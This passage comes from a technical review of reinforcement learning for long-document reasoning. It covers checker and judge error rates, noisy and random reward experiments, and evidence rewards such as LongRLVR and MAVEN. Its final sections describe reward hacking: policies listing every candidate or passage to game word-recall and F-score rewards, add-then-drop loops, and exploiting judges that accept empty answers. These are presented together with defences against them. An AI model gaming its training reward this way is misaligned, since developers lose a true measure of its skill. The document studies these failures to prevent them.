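DPO needs no score during training, but somebody has to label the pairs first, and any labelling error stays in the data. If a pair wrongly marks 28 percent as chosen and 20 percent as rejected, every pass over the data pushes the policy towards 28 percent. The DPO loss gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks against their labels, so a mislabelled pair can get more weight than a correct one. However, the developer can inspect the pairs before training, and the number of bad ones doesn't grow. In GRPO, the reward's error rate can change whenever the policy starts to write different answers.

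Verifiable rewards are useful for long documents mainly because the checker doesn't have to read them. If the data include a reference answer, the checker only has to compare the policy's answer with it, which is no harder for a 60,000-token document than for a single paragraph. LongReward's judge, by contrast, had to search the documents for evidence, and its scores agreed with human rankings only 66 percent of the time.

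### The checkers and their errors

The table shows how six kinds of checker can go wrong on the company reports. The reference answer is "20 percent" for all but two of them. For word recall, it is "underlying profit rose by 20 percent". For the executed query, the question is how many millions profit rose by, and the true answer is 15.

| Checker | What it tests | Wrong answer it may accept | Right answer it may reject |
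|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the final answer is identical to the reference | Almost none | "20%" |
| Containment | Whether the reference appears in the response | "120 percent" | "20%" |
| Word recall | What share of the reference's words the answer contains | "underlying profit rose by 28 percent" | "it went up by a fifth" |
| Multiple choice | Whether the letter is right | A lucky guess | The right option without its letter |
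| Executed query | Whether the number equals the result of a database query | 16, if the table omits the notes | 15, for the same reason |
| Judge | Whether a language model considers the two answers equivalent | "20 million" | "from 75 to 90 million" |

When exact match makes a mistake, it usually rejects a right answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99 percent of the answers that rule-based checkers accept in mathematics are right. These checkers recognise 86 to 93 percent of right answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. Answers to questions about documents are often names or phrases, so the rate at which right answers are rejected is probably closer to that for science than for mathematics. Lv and colleagues limited the problem by using exact match only for short reference answers.

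Exact match can also teach formatting instead of reading. Suppose the reference answer is "20 percent". If all eight rollouts write "20%", they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If one writes "20 percent" instead, it gets an advantage of +2.65, although its answer means the same as the others. Training then raises the score by teaching the policy to spell out "percent".

Word recall gives partial credit, and it can give a wrong answer more credit than a correct one. The wrong answer "Underlying profit rose by 28 percent" contains five of the reference's six words and scores 0.83, while the correct answer "It went up by a fifth" contains only "by" and scores 0.17. The F1 score also penalizes surplus words, but this barely helps here, because the wrong answer's only surplus word is "28" and it still scores 0.83. F1 makes more sense for lists, where finding three of four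 items is better than finding two. Lv and colleagues used it for tasks in which the policy has to find every relevant item.

Multiple choice avoids most disputes about wording, but it has the highest rate of accidental false accepts. If the policy works out the answer on 1 percent of its attempts and otherwise guesses among four options, it gives the right letter nearly 26 percent of the time. Only about one in 26 of those correct answers comes from reading the document.

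The reference answer comes from running a query, and it is easy to check whether the model's number matches it. The reference answer can be wrong if the table contains errors or if the question was translated into the wrong query. Gupta and Joshi report that 62 percent of a sample of questions paired with database queries contained annotation errors. Error rates will differ between datasets, but a query can run without a fault and still answer the wrong question.

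Language-model judges recognise right answers that are worded differently, but they tend to accept too many wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is therefore about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the judge. One reward model for mathematics had the opposite problem, accepting only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejecting 39 percent of right ones. Some judges accept responses that contain no answer, and a model being trained can learn to exploit this.

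Lv and colleagues matched the scoring rule to the task and used no judges. Exact match and multiple choice cover 64 percent of their examples, and programs also compute the rewards for rankings, tables and summaries. This approach works less well for summaries, which are scored with ROUGE-L. It measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference in the same order, so a good summary in different words scores badly.

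### Combining a rule with a judge

For QwenLong-L1, Wan and colleagues rewarded each response with the higher of two scores, one from exact match and the other from a judge model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They prompted the policy to end with a fixed phrase so that a program could extract the final answer. The judge received the question, the extracted answer and the reference answer, but not the documents, and was instructed to compare the two answers without solving the problem. The team considered a small model sufficient because comparing two answers is relatively simple.

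Under this rule, a response passes if either check accepts it. "20%" is now rewarded, but so is any wrong answer that the judge accepts. The judge would nearly always accept an answer identical to the reference anyway, so the combination should make almost the same errors as the judge alone. Compared with exact match alone, it can only accept more answers, both right and wrong, although Wan and colleagues say that it balances precision and recall.

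Even so, a small judge can be useful. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar arrangement for mathematics, TinyV, which consults a 1.5-billion-parameter model only when the rule rejects an answer. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent slower. When testing QwenLong-L1, Wan and colleagues kept the same rule but replaced the small judge with DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. If the policy had learned only to satisfy the small judge, its test scores probably wouldn't have risen as they did. The two judges may still share some errors, such as accepting a vague answer.

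In *QwenLong-L1.5*, the rule accepts an output if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Otherwise, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, judges the output. This larger judge should be better at difficult comparisons, and the new training data include questions about viewpoints and causes, where two correct answers can look quite different. However, containment is looser than exact match. If the reference answer is 15, a simple text search also accepts 115, and it may accept a response that considers 15 and then settles on 16. The judge can't correct these errors because it reviews only the outputs that the rule didn't accept.

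It isn't clear how much the larger judge improved the trained model, because the data and the training procedure also changed. Experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest that a judge's accuracy matters a good deal, up to a point. In one, training with judges at most 81 percent accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges at least 92 percent accurate improved it. In another, on code, the best reward reached 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter checker and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. But a mathematics checker that was far more accurate than the usual rule improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

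### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect checker can't correct a wrong reference answer. If the data wrongly give 28 percent as the answer to the question about underlying profit, the checker will accept "28 percent" and reject "20 percent". A better judge will only apply the wrong answer more consistently. J is negative for that question whenever the policy's wrong answers include 28 percent, and the error recurs on every pass over the data.

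*LongForge* (Chen, Jia et al., 2026) measured how well documents support the synthetic answers in seven public long-context datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. A language model found the passages that each sentence of an answer relied on and judged whether each step of the reasoning followed from them. It found 23.3 percent of the steps unsupported, and only 43.8 percent of the answers had support for every step. The average share of supported steps per answer ranged from 57 to 91 percent across the datasets. Two human auditors checked 346 examples, and the stricter one agreed with about 93 percent of the model's judgments on individual steps. The 23.3 percent figure could therefore be off by several points, but many steps are clearly unsupported.

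These datasets are for supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates the whole answer. In GRPO, an unsupported step in a worked solution matters only if it makes the final answer wrong, and the 23.3 percent doesn't show how often that happens. The measurements apply more directly to DPO, because one of the datasets, SEALONG, consists of preference pairs. In 19.2 percent of the examples, the chosen response answered none of what the question asked. Training on such a pair can't teach the model the right answer, even if the chosen response was better than the rejected one.

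Unsupported steps also don't predict training results very well. In LongMagpie, 29 percent of the answers had more than half their steps unsupported. Yet of the seven existing datasets, fine-tuning on LongMagpie produced the best models from both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. For both, it beat LongAlign, the dataset with the best-supported reasoning, by more than four points on average. The datasets differ in many other ways, so errors may still do harm, but the results suggest that the kind of question can matter more than flawless reasoning, at least when models learn by imitation.

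*LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) found a clearer effect with GRPO. Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote questions and answers about long documents, then rated its own work. Training Qwen2.5-7B-1M separately on the best-rated, median-rated and worst-rated examples gave scores of 38.6, 36.6 and 34.8 on LongBench v2, compared with 33.0 before training. Higher-rated data gave higher scores, as one would expect, but the gap between best and worst is only about 19 of the test's 503 questions. Even the worst-rated data seem to have helped slightly.

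The rating combined how clear the question was, how faithful the answer was and how necessary the cited evidence was, so wrong answers may account for only part of the difference. Bad evidence labels would also have hurt, since LongRLVR rewards the policy for identifying the right passages. Because the same model wrote and rated the examples, it could have rated an answer highly even if that answer missed the warehouse note.

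Discarding questions that a strong model rarely solves, as Lv and colleagues did, may also hurt performance. When LongRLVR removed hard questions from its data, the score fell from 38.6 to 35.8, although the two papers define difficulty differently.

### Experiments with noisy rewards

Researchers isolate the effect of checker errors by corrupting a reliable checker's scores at a known rate. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) does this for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Average accuracy was 48.4 percent with clean rewards, 47.8 percent with 10 percent false rejects and 46.8 percent with 10 percent false accepts. False accepts lowered accuracy more, even though both kinds of error give a J of 0.9.

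*Rate or Fate?* (2026) found a similar pattern with much noisier rewards. It trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem. With clean rewards, the model solved 20.8 percent of the test problems on the first attempt. At a J of 0.3, it solved 16.0 percent when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 percent when most were false accepts. GRPO can therefore still learn from a very unreliable checker if the checker's errors are random.

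If a verifier's error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests two corrections with a verifier that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones. One correction replaces each reward R with (R − 0.1)/0.7, so an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. On average, right answers then receive a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel this change, so the correction has to be applied after that step. Models trained with either correction performed almost as well as models trained with clean rewards.

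However, random errors are a poor model of wrong reference answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier claims of robustness relied on supposedly wrong labels, some of which were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4 percent of the labels in one such set were correct. When researchers used a model's own wrong answers as labels, accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent of labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. A noise correction failed even when given the true error rates, and the only remedy that worked was rechecking the labels.

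This is probably the noise experiment most relevant to long documents, even though it used short maths problems. When a language model writes the reference answers, it will tend to miss the same distant footnotes as the policy, so the policy will often be rewarded for giving the same wrong answer. Rechecking the answers also takes much more work with long documents, because someone has to read the documents.

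### Experiments with random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The policy should learn nothing when a coin toss decides each reward, because J is 0. Even deliberately incorrect rewards produced large gains.

One explanation is that GRPO's clipping favours what the model already tends to do. With a clipping limit of 0.2, GRPO stops raising the probability of a token that started at 0.1 once it reaches 0.12. For a token that started at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards can therefore keep strengthening likely tokens after they have stopped strengthening unlikely ones. In Qwen2.5-Math, this made code-style reasoning more common, which happens to help with mathematics.

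Other researchers dispute this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to test problems that Qwen had seen before. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test that Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) points out that a model can be good at a task without having seen the test, and argues that this existing ability is what matters.

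Researchers have also questioned the mechanism and the measurements. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy and doesn't provide useful information about answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. If a model's starting score is low because it uses the wrong answer format, learning the format will look like better reasoning.

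Memorised benchmarks in Qwen can't explain every gain from random rewards, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a version of OLMo-2, an open model from a different family, that was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens and an instruction to solve a maths problem. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent, but the outcome was very different without the instruction. The training contained no problems to solve and no correct answers, so it must have brought out an ability that the model already had.

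These experiments used short prompts, and some of the explanations apply to long documents better than others. Clipping can't have produced the gains in *QwenLong-L1.5*, which made only one update per batch. It could have contributed to the gains in *QwenLong-L1*, which split each batch into four. Memorised answers are less of a concern when developers remove questions that a model can answer without the documents, as *QwenLong-L1.5* did.

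On long inputs, verifiable rewards seem most likely to bring out existing abilities, since most of the starting models are from the Qwen family. In LoongRL, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 17 points from training on ordinary questions alone, and it may already have been capable of much of the reasoning this required. A run with random rewards would show how much of that gain depended on rewarding correct answers. The further 6 points from KeyChain are easier to interpret, because both models compared had been trained with GRPO.

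## Is a correct final answer enough to teach a model to find the evidence?

Even a perfect checker scores only the final answer. Suppose one rollout finds three of the four passages in the company reports, misses the warehouse note and answers 28 percent. It gets a reward of 0, the same as a rollout that found nothing. Another rollout reaches the correct answer of 20 percent only because its two errors cancel, and it gets a reward of 1. Some researchers therefore add an evidence reward for finding or using the passages that the answer depends on. Others keep the plain answer reward and focus on making the training questions more varied.

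### Why the signal for one passage can vanish

The most developed argument for an evidence reward comes from LongRLVR, in which Chen and colleagues treat answering as two steps. The policy first selects some passages from the document and then writes an answer based on them. Let G be the set of needed passages and Z the set the policy selects. They assume that

average answer reward for a given selection = μ₀ + f(Z ∩ G)

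Here μ₀ is the reward the policy gets anyway, for instance from lucky guesses. The function f depends only on which of the needed passages the policy has selected. It is zero if there are none, and it never falls when the policy adds another one. (This means that irrelevant passages do no harm, which is a generous assumption.)

Let p be the probability that the policy selects a particular needed passage. Training changes p by adjusting an underlying score, the passage's logit. The first proposition gives the gradient of the average reward with respect to that score:

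gradient = p(1 − p) × (average f with the passage − average f without it)

gradient ≤ p(1 − p) × δ × P(the passage makes a difference)

where δ is the most that the passage can add to the reward. The last factor causes the trouble, because a passage may make a difference only if the policy has already selected the others.

Suppose the policy selects each of the four passages in the company reports independently with probability 0.2 and gets a reward of 1 only if it selects all four. Selecting the warehouse note increases the reward only when the policy also selects the other three, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.008. The gradient for the note is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.008, or about 0.0013.

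In the second proposition, the policy also gets a reward of α for each needed passage it selects. This adds α × p(1 − p) to the gradient, plus terms that are zero if the selections are independent. With α at 0.25, the addition is 0.25 × 0.16, or 0.04, which is about 30 times the signal from the answer. It doesn't depend on whether the policy has found the other three passages.

In practice, GRPO would rarely sample a success. The policy selects all four passages with probability 0.0016, so only about 1.3 percent of groups of eight contain any correct rollouts. The proof leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives these rare successes more weight. But with groups of eight, the division raises the average signal only from 0.0013 to about 0.0034.

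Chen and colleagues intend the bound to cover policies that tend to select certain passages together, but two steps in the proof hold only if the selections are independent. Suppose the policy selects all four passages with probability 0.2 and otherwise selects none. The true gradient is then 0.16, but the bound is 0.032. The conclusion still holds in a simpler form. If the reward requires every needed passage, the gradient is exactly q(1 − p), where q is the probability of selecting them all, whether or not the selections are independent.

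The answer reward is therefore weak on questions that the policy almost never gets right, but not necessarily on others. If the policy selects each of the four passages with probability 0.71, it selects all four 25 percent of the time. The signal from the answer reward is then 0.073, compared with 0.052 from the evidence reward. Many teams keep only questions that the model sometimes answers correctly, and the theory doesn't predict a vanishing signal for those.

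### How LongRLVR rewards evidence

LongRLVR makes the selection visible. Each document comes in numbered passages, and the policy lists the numbers of the ones it needs before it answers. A program compares this list with the recorded evidence using an F-score, which combines precision P (the share of listed passages that are needed) with recall R (the share of needed passages that are listed):

F = 5PR / (4P + R)

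This version gives recall more weight than precision. Recall alone would reward the policy for listing every passage. The rewards are

evidence reward = 0.1 × F + 0.9 × answer reward × F

total reward = answer reward + evidence reward

so the policy can earn most of the evidence reward only by also answering correctly. The table applies this to four rollouts on the company reports.

| Passages listed | Answer | F | Total reward |
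|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 20 percent | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| The two headline profits | 20 percent | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| All but the warehouse note | 28 percent | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| None of the four | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

If every answer in a group is wrong, plain GRPO provides no learning signal, but here the rollout that found three passages still scores above the rest. Its small reward of 0.08 doesn't weaken the update, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The lucky answer based on two passages still gets a far higher reward than the rollout that found three, although it no longer gets as much as the answer based on all four.

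Chen and colleagues trained three models on 46,000 synthetic questions about books, research papers and code, with documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. On RULER-QA, the part of RULER whose questions require several facts, Qwen2.5-14B-1M scored 75.20 before training, 73.17 after plain GRPO and 88.90 after LongRLVR. The gain over the starting model was largest at 128,000 tokens, twice the maximum training length, where the score rose from 64.4 to 83.5.

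Training with plain GRPO lowered the model's score in that case, but not in general. It raised the RULER-QA score by 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B-1M and by 5.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, while LongRLVR raised it by 13.7 and 17.6.

When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with the answer reward alone, the share of needed passages it listed soon stopped rising, as the theory predicts. With the evidence reward alone, it became good at listing passages, but its LongBench v2 score rose quickly at first and then fell. Finding evidence evidently helps, but without an answer reward, nothing trains the model to keep reasoning correctly. The best mixture gave a small part of the evidence reward regardless of the answer and the rest only when the answer was correct. Performance was worse when the whole evidence reward required a correct answer, and also when none of it did.

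Two features of the data make the size of these gains harder to interpret. First, the questions may suit an answer reward poorly. In the paper's sample question, the model has to explain why a fictional civilisation disappeared, and the reference answer is a sentence that lists several causes. Such an answer is harder to mark right or wrong than a percentage, which may have weakened plain GRPO. Second, the model that wrote each question also decided which passages were needed to answer it. If that model overlooked the warehouse note, the policy would get a lower F-score for listing it.

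### Information gain without evidence labels

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, avoid the need for evidence labels. Their policy quotes from the document while it reasons, and a second model with fixed parameters, the verifier, measures how much the document helps to predict each quotation:

reward for a quotation = 1 − (loss with the question and document / loss without them)

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token. A loss of 3.0 without the document and 0.3 with it gives a reward of 0.9. The evidence reward is the average of these rewards over all the quotations in a rollout.

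This measures relevance only indirectly. Any exact quotation becomes easier to predict once the verifier is given the text it came from, so an irrelevant quotation also receives some reward. In tests with planted facts, the relevant quotation always scored higher than the irrelevant one, with an average lead of 0.25 to 0.40 across three kinds of distractor. Those are fairly easy cases, and it is less clear that the verifier would rank a note about a warehouse above the headline profit, since both are specific facts about the company that bear on the question.

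The information-gain reward still helped. Yu and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with and without it, using the same prompt asking for quotations. The model scored 31.8 on LongBench v2 with only the answer and format rewards, and 36.2 with information gain added. Repeating the evaluation with three random seeds gave scores from 35.8 to 37.8, although all three came from a single training run. Before this training, the fine-tuned model scored 26.6, while Alibaba's own release of Qwen3-8B scored 33.0, so LongR's lead over the public release is smaller than its lead over its starting point.

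### Rewards for revising the evidence

A passage's value can depend on which passages the policy already has. The profit of 96 million in the 2023 report looks sufficient until the policy finds the note about the warehouse. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) bases its "evidence-state rewards" on this dependence. The policy keeps a list of quoted passages and can add a passage, drop one, or add a "link" that explains how two of them fit together.

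To value a list, a fixed verifier model reads the question and the listed passages and computes its loss on the correct answer. The value is the fraction by which the list reduces that loss compared with no passages. For example, if the loss is 2.0 with no passages and 0.5 with all four, the value is 0.75. If removing the warehouse note raises the loss to 1.5, the value drops to 0.25, so the note contributes 0.5.

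The reward for adding a passage combines its immediate effect on the value with its contribution to the final list. The contribution to the final list matters when a passage seems useless until another one turns up. The reward for dropping a passage is the resulting change in the value, and linking two passages is rewarded if they are worth more together than separately. GRPO then computes a separate advantage for each type of action and applies it only to the tokens of that action. GRPO can therefore penalize adding a misleading passage and reward dropping it later in the same rollout.

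Gao and Marttinen also tested rewarding the policy for the F-score of its final list of passages, but not for its individual actions. This resembles LongRLVR's reward, except that it weighs precision and recall equally. On LongBench v2 it scored only 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than the answer reward alone, while MAVEN scored 4.6 to 5.3 points higher. Telling the policy to explore and revise its list, without rewarding the actions, added almost nothing more.

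A cruder way to reward the policy for using evidence is to compare the wording of its reasoning with the document. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 copied more from the needed passages, and less from the rest, when it answered long arithmetic problems correctly than when it answered them wrongly. Their reward adds to the score for word sequences shared with the needed passages and subtracts from it for those shared with the rest. With three Qwen3.5 models, this raised the average over five benchmarks by up to 4.6 points compared with rewarding the answer alone. The result is useful because these models are newer than those in most of the other experiments.

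### Rubrics and distractors from search agents

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, changed both the data and the reward. They followed links between Wikipedia articles for eight steps and had a language model write a question that requires every step. A search agent then tried to answer the question using the web. They chose distractors first from documents the agent opened and read but didn't cite, then from documents that appeared in its search results but it never opened. The finished inputs were about 128,000 tokens long.

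The names of the people, places and things along the eight steps serve as a rubric, or checklist. The more of these names a response mentions, the higher its rubric score R, which a program scales so that the best response in each group gets 1. The reward is

0.7 + 0.3 × R if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

A wrong answer gets no reward however much evidence it uses, so this reward can't fix the vanishing signal in LongRLVR's theory. It does distinguish correct answers that used the evidence from those that didn't. It can also produce a signal when all eight rollouts are correct, where plain GRPO has none.

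Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 53.3 over five benchmarks before training, 53.7 after training with the answer reward alone, and 59.0 after training with the rubric. The rubric's advantage was smaller for the other two models, at 0.9 and 1.4 points. Giving the rubric reward to wrong answers too lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average to 57.1. A small unconditional reward helped in LongRLVR, but it was a tenth of the evidence reward, and the policy earned it by listing passages rather than mentioning names.

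The choice of distractors also affected the results. With the same rubric reward and questions, random distractors gave 55.7, the results of a single web search gave 56.7, and the agent's documents, with those it had read placed first, gave 59.0. Only about 1 percent of the random distractors mentioned a name from the rubric, compared with 50 percent of the agent's documents. In the company reports, a good distractor would be a note about the sale of a different building in a different year.

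Lin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the best one, which probably makes all the trained models look slightly better than they are.

### The evidence rewards side by side

LongBench v2 is the only test that most of these experiments share. Each row of the table compares training with and without the extra reward, using the same data and starting model.

| Extra reward | Model | Before training | Answer reward only | With the extra reward |
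|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongRLVR | Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| LongRLVR | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| LongRLVR | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| F-score on final list | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| F-score on final list | Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| F-score on final list | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 43.7 | 43.5 | 44.6 |
| MAVEN | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
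| MAVEN | Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0 | 38.8 | 43.5 |
| MAVEN | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 43.7 | 43.5 | 48.8 |
| LongR | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 26.6 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| LongTraceRL | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 25.6 | 27.5 |
| LongTraceRL | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 41.7 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| LongTraceRL | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 49.9 | 51.8 | 51.3 |

The extra reward helped in every row but the last, though some of the differences are small (one point is only about five questions). The answer reward alone did little except in LongR, where the starting model had been fine-tuned only briefly.

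### The case for varied data

Unlike the earlier results, those of Xu and colleagues suggest that an answer reward can teach a model to read long documents. Training on their mixture of eight datasets raised the average scores of three Qwen3 models by 3.2 to 7.2 points without any evidence reward. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's LongBench v2 score rose from 40.6 to 47.6, but training the same model on LongTraceRL's questions with the answer reward alone lowered its score by a point.

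Xu and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasoning itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored whether the reasoning was coherent and combined the retrieved information correctly. In a run of 50 steps, adding this reward lowered the average from 57.6 to 56.3. They suggest that the judge's scores were too noisy, or that the varied data already provided enough signal. Their data had no labels showing which passages each answer needs, so the run doesn't test evidence rewards, and they don't claim it does. Without such labels, a judge could easily give a high score to a tidy calculation that ends in 28 percent.

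The theory behind LongRLVR helps explain why an answer reward worked better on this mixture. About a fifth of the examples are retrieval tasks, which mostly involve finding the right text, so the answer reward is already close to an evidence reward. Most of the datasets score answers by word recall, which gives partial credit. In one small dataset, the policy must answer several questions hidden in the documents, and each one it finds raises the reward. The team's filter also removed the hardest questions, for which the answer signal is weakest. By contrast, LongTraceRL's questions all require eight steps and a single correct answer at the end.

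### Do the results conflict?

The experiments show that answer rewards can improve long-context reasoning, but an evidence reward may still add to that improvement on a given set of questions. Xu and colleagues varied the data and kept the reward simple, while the other teams mostly varied the reward on fixed data.

The starting models also differ. LongRLVR's largest gains came from Qwen2.5 and Llama models that don't normally reason at length, and asking such a model to list its evidence before it answers may teach it a habit that reasoning models already have. When Lin and colleagues trained three reasoning models with LongRLVR's data and reward, the gains were much smaller. The average over their five benchmarks rose by 3.2 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and fell by 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Training the 30-billion-parameter model on the older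 DocQA-RL-1.6K data with only an answer reward gave an average of 63.3, compared with 61.6 for LongRLVR and 63.7 for LongTraceRL. But Lin and colleagues didn't train on LongRLVR's data with the answer reward alone, so their comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the data and how much from the reward.

The published scores allow a rough comparison between varied data and LongTraceRL. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and their evaluations share four benchmarks: AA-LCR, FRAMES, LongBench v2 and LongReason. The table shows average scores across these four.

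| Model | Training | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Varied data, answer reward | 55.7 | 64.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | LongTraceRL | 57.5 | 62.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Varied data, answer reward | 64.8 | 70.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | LongTraceRL | 65.5 | 68.0 | 2.6 |

Both models scored higher after training on the varied data, without any evidence reward. The margin is uncertain because the teams ran the tests differently. For example, Xu and colleagues allowed outputs of up to 60,000 tokens and Lin and colleagues only 32,000, and the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.5 on LongReason in one paper and 78.5 in the other. The varied mixture also had five times as many examples. Still, a developer who could make only one of the two changes would have some reason to choose the varied data.

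A direct comparison would train the same model on the varied mixture with and without an evidence reward, then do the same on a narrower dataset. None of these teams ran that comparison. It shouldn't be very hard to set up, because a program scattered the pieces of the maths problems and planted the retrieval facts, so it could also record where it put them. Labelling the questions about real documents would take more work, since somebody would have to find every passage that changes the answer.

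## How do models exploit the reward when the data are synthetic?

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. The usual test for it compares the training reward with an independent measure of the same skill over the course of training. If the reward keeps rising while the independent measure stays flat or falls, the policy has learned something other than the skill. The independent measure has to score answers differently or use questions from another source, because otherwise a trick that works in training will also work in the test.

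Synthetic data make reward exploitation more likely because one program or model produces thousands of examples in the same way, so a trick that works on one probably works on most. Teams don't always track both measures, though, and some describe a weakness they guarded against without showing that a policy exploited it.

### Loopholes in the scoring rule

Xu and colleagues score most of their data by word recall, so extra words in an answer don't lower the score. In one dataset, CrossEntity, the model compares several people or things, for example to say which of a group of basketball players was youngest when he won his first championship. A policy that names every player always includes the right one and gets full marks.

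Suppose the policy picks the right player on 40 percent of its attempts. A single name then earns an average reward of 0.4 and a full list earns 1, so GRPO makes lists more common. Once all eight rollouts in a group are lists, they all earn the maximum reward, so the policy stops learning from the question.

To prevent this, Xu and colleagues used a judge model instead of word recall for CrossEntity. They anticipated the problem and didn't report a policy that had learned to list. They also used a judge for their maths problems, but only because word recall gives no credit for writing the same number in another form. The other six of their eight datasets, with 57 percent of the examples, still use word recall, and at least one of these seems open to the same trick. When asked who enjoys fish, a policy could name everyone whose tastes the text mentions. If this happened, it didn't spoil the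 training, because scores also rose on multiple-choice tests, where listing doesn't help.

The F1 score penalises surplus words, but it doesn't fully remove the incentive to list every candidate. If there are six one-word names, listing them all gives a recall of 1 and a precision of one sixth, so the F1 is 0.29. A policy that picks the right name less than 29 percent of the time therefore gets a higher average reward by listing all six. Checking only whether the answer contains the reference doesn't penalise listing at all. Gao and Marttinen use that rule for the final answer in MAVEN, although they test the trained models partly on multiple-choice questions.

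A judge can mark lists as wrong, but the policy may then learn to give the empty answers that some judges accept.

Lv and colleagues use nine scoring rules for nine kinds of task, so a trick that exploits one rule may earn no reward under another. They didn't test whether this variety reduces hacking, but they did evaluate their 30-billion-parameter model on independent benchmarks. Its score on LongMemEval, which tests memory of long conversations, rose from 61.6 to 75.2, and its scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning rose by 0.8 to 2.2 points. LongMemEval partly resembles the training data, which included questions about long dialogues, but gains on such different tests suggest that the policy learned more than how to satisfy the rules.

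### Loopholes in evidence rewards

Rewards for finding evidence have a similar weakness, because a policy can get full recall by listing every passage. Chen and colleagues anticipated this and used an F-score in LongRLVR instead of recall alone. The fewer passages there are, the less the F-score penalizes listing them all. If the company reports have 64 passages and four are needed, listing all 64 gives an F-score of 0.25. If they have only 16, listing all of them gives 0.63 and listing exactly two of the four gives 0.56, so a policy that can find only half the evidence would do better by listing everything. When Chen and colleagues gave recall even more weight within the F-score, performance on LongBench v2 fell, which they attribute to the policy listing too many irrelevant passages.

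The clearest observed case on long documents is the same team's run with the evidence reward alone. The policy became good at listing passages, but its LongBench v2 score eventually fell. This fits the test for reward hacking, although the policy didn't really use a trick, since it was rewarded for listing passages. Adding the answer reward prevented the decline, which is direct evidence for this defence.

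MAVEN rewards individual changes to a list of evidence, which the policy could also exploit. Suppose it adds a misleading passage that lowers the value of its list by 0.2, then removes it. Adding the passage gives a reward of -0.12, because the immediate effect makes up 60 percent of that reward, while removing it gives 0.2, for a net gain of 0.08. GRPO rescales and weights the two rewards before the update, so training may not favor this loop in practice. Gao and Marttinen still limited each rollout to seven additions and three removals to prevent such loops. They don't compare this with training without limits, so they don't show whether the loops would occur without them.

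MAVEN's rewards don't use labels for the needed passages, but its effect on the choice of evidence was also tested on 150 separate questions that have such labels. Qwen2.5-14B's final lists came to include more than 85 percent of the needed passages, and the share of distractors in them fell. Replacing the verifier with a model from an earlier Qwen generation hardly changed the benchmark results. If the policy had mainly been exploiting the verifier's quirks, its choice of evidence on the labelled questions probably wouldn't have improved in this way.

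### Correct answers without the intended reading

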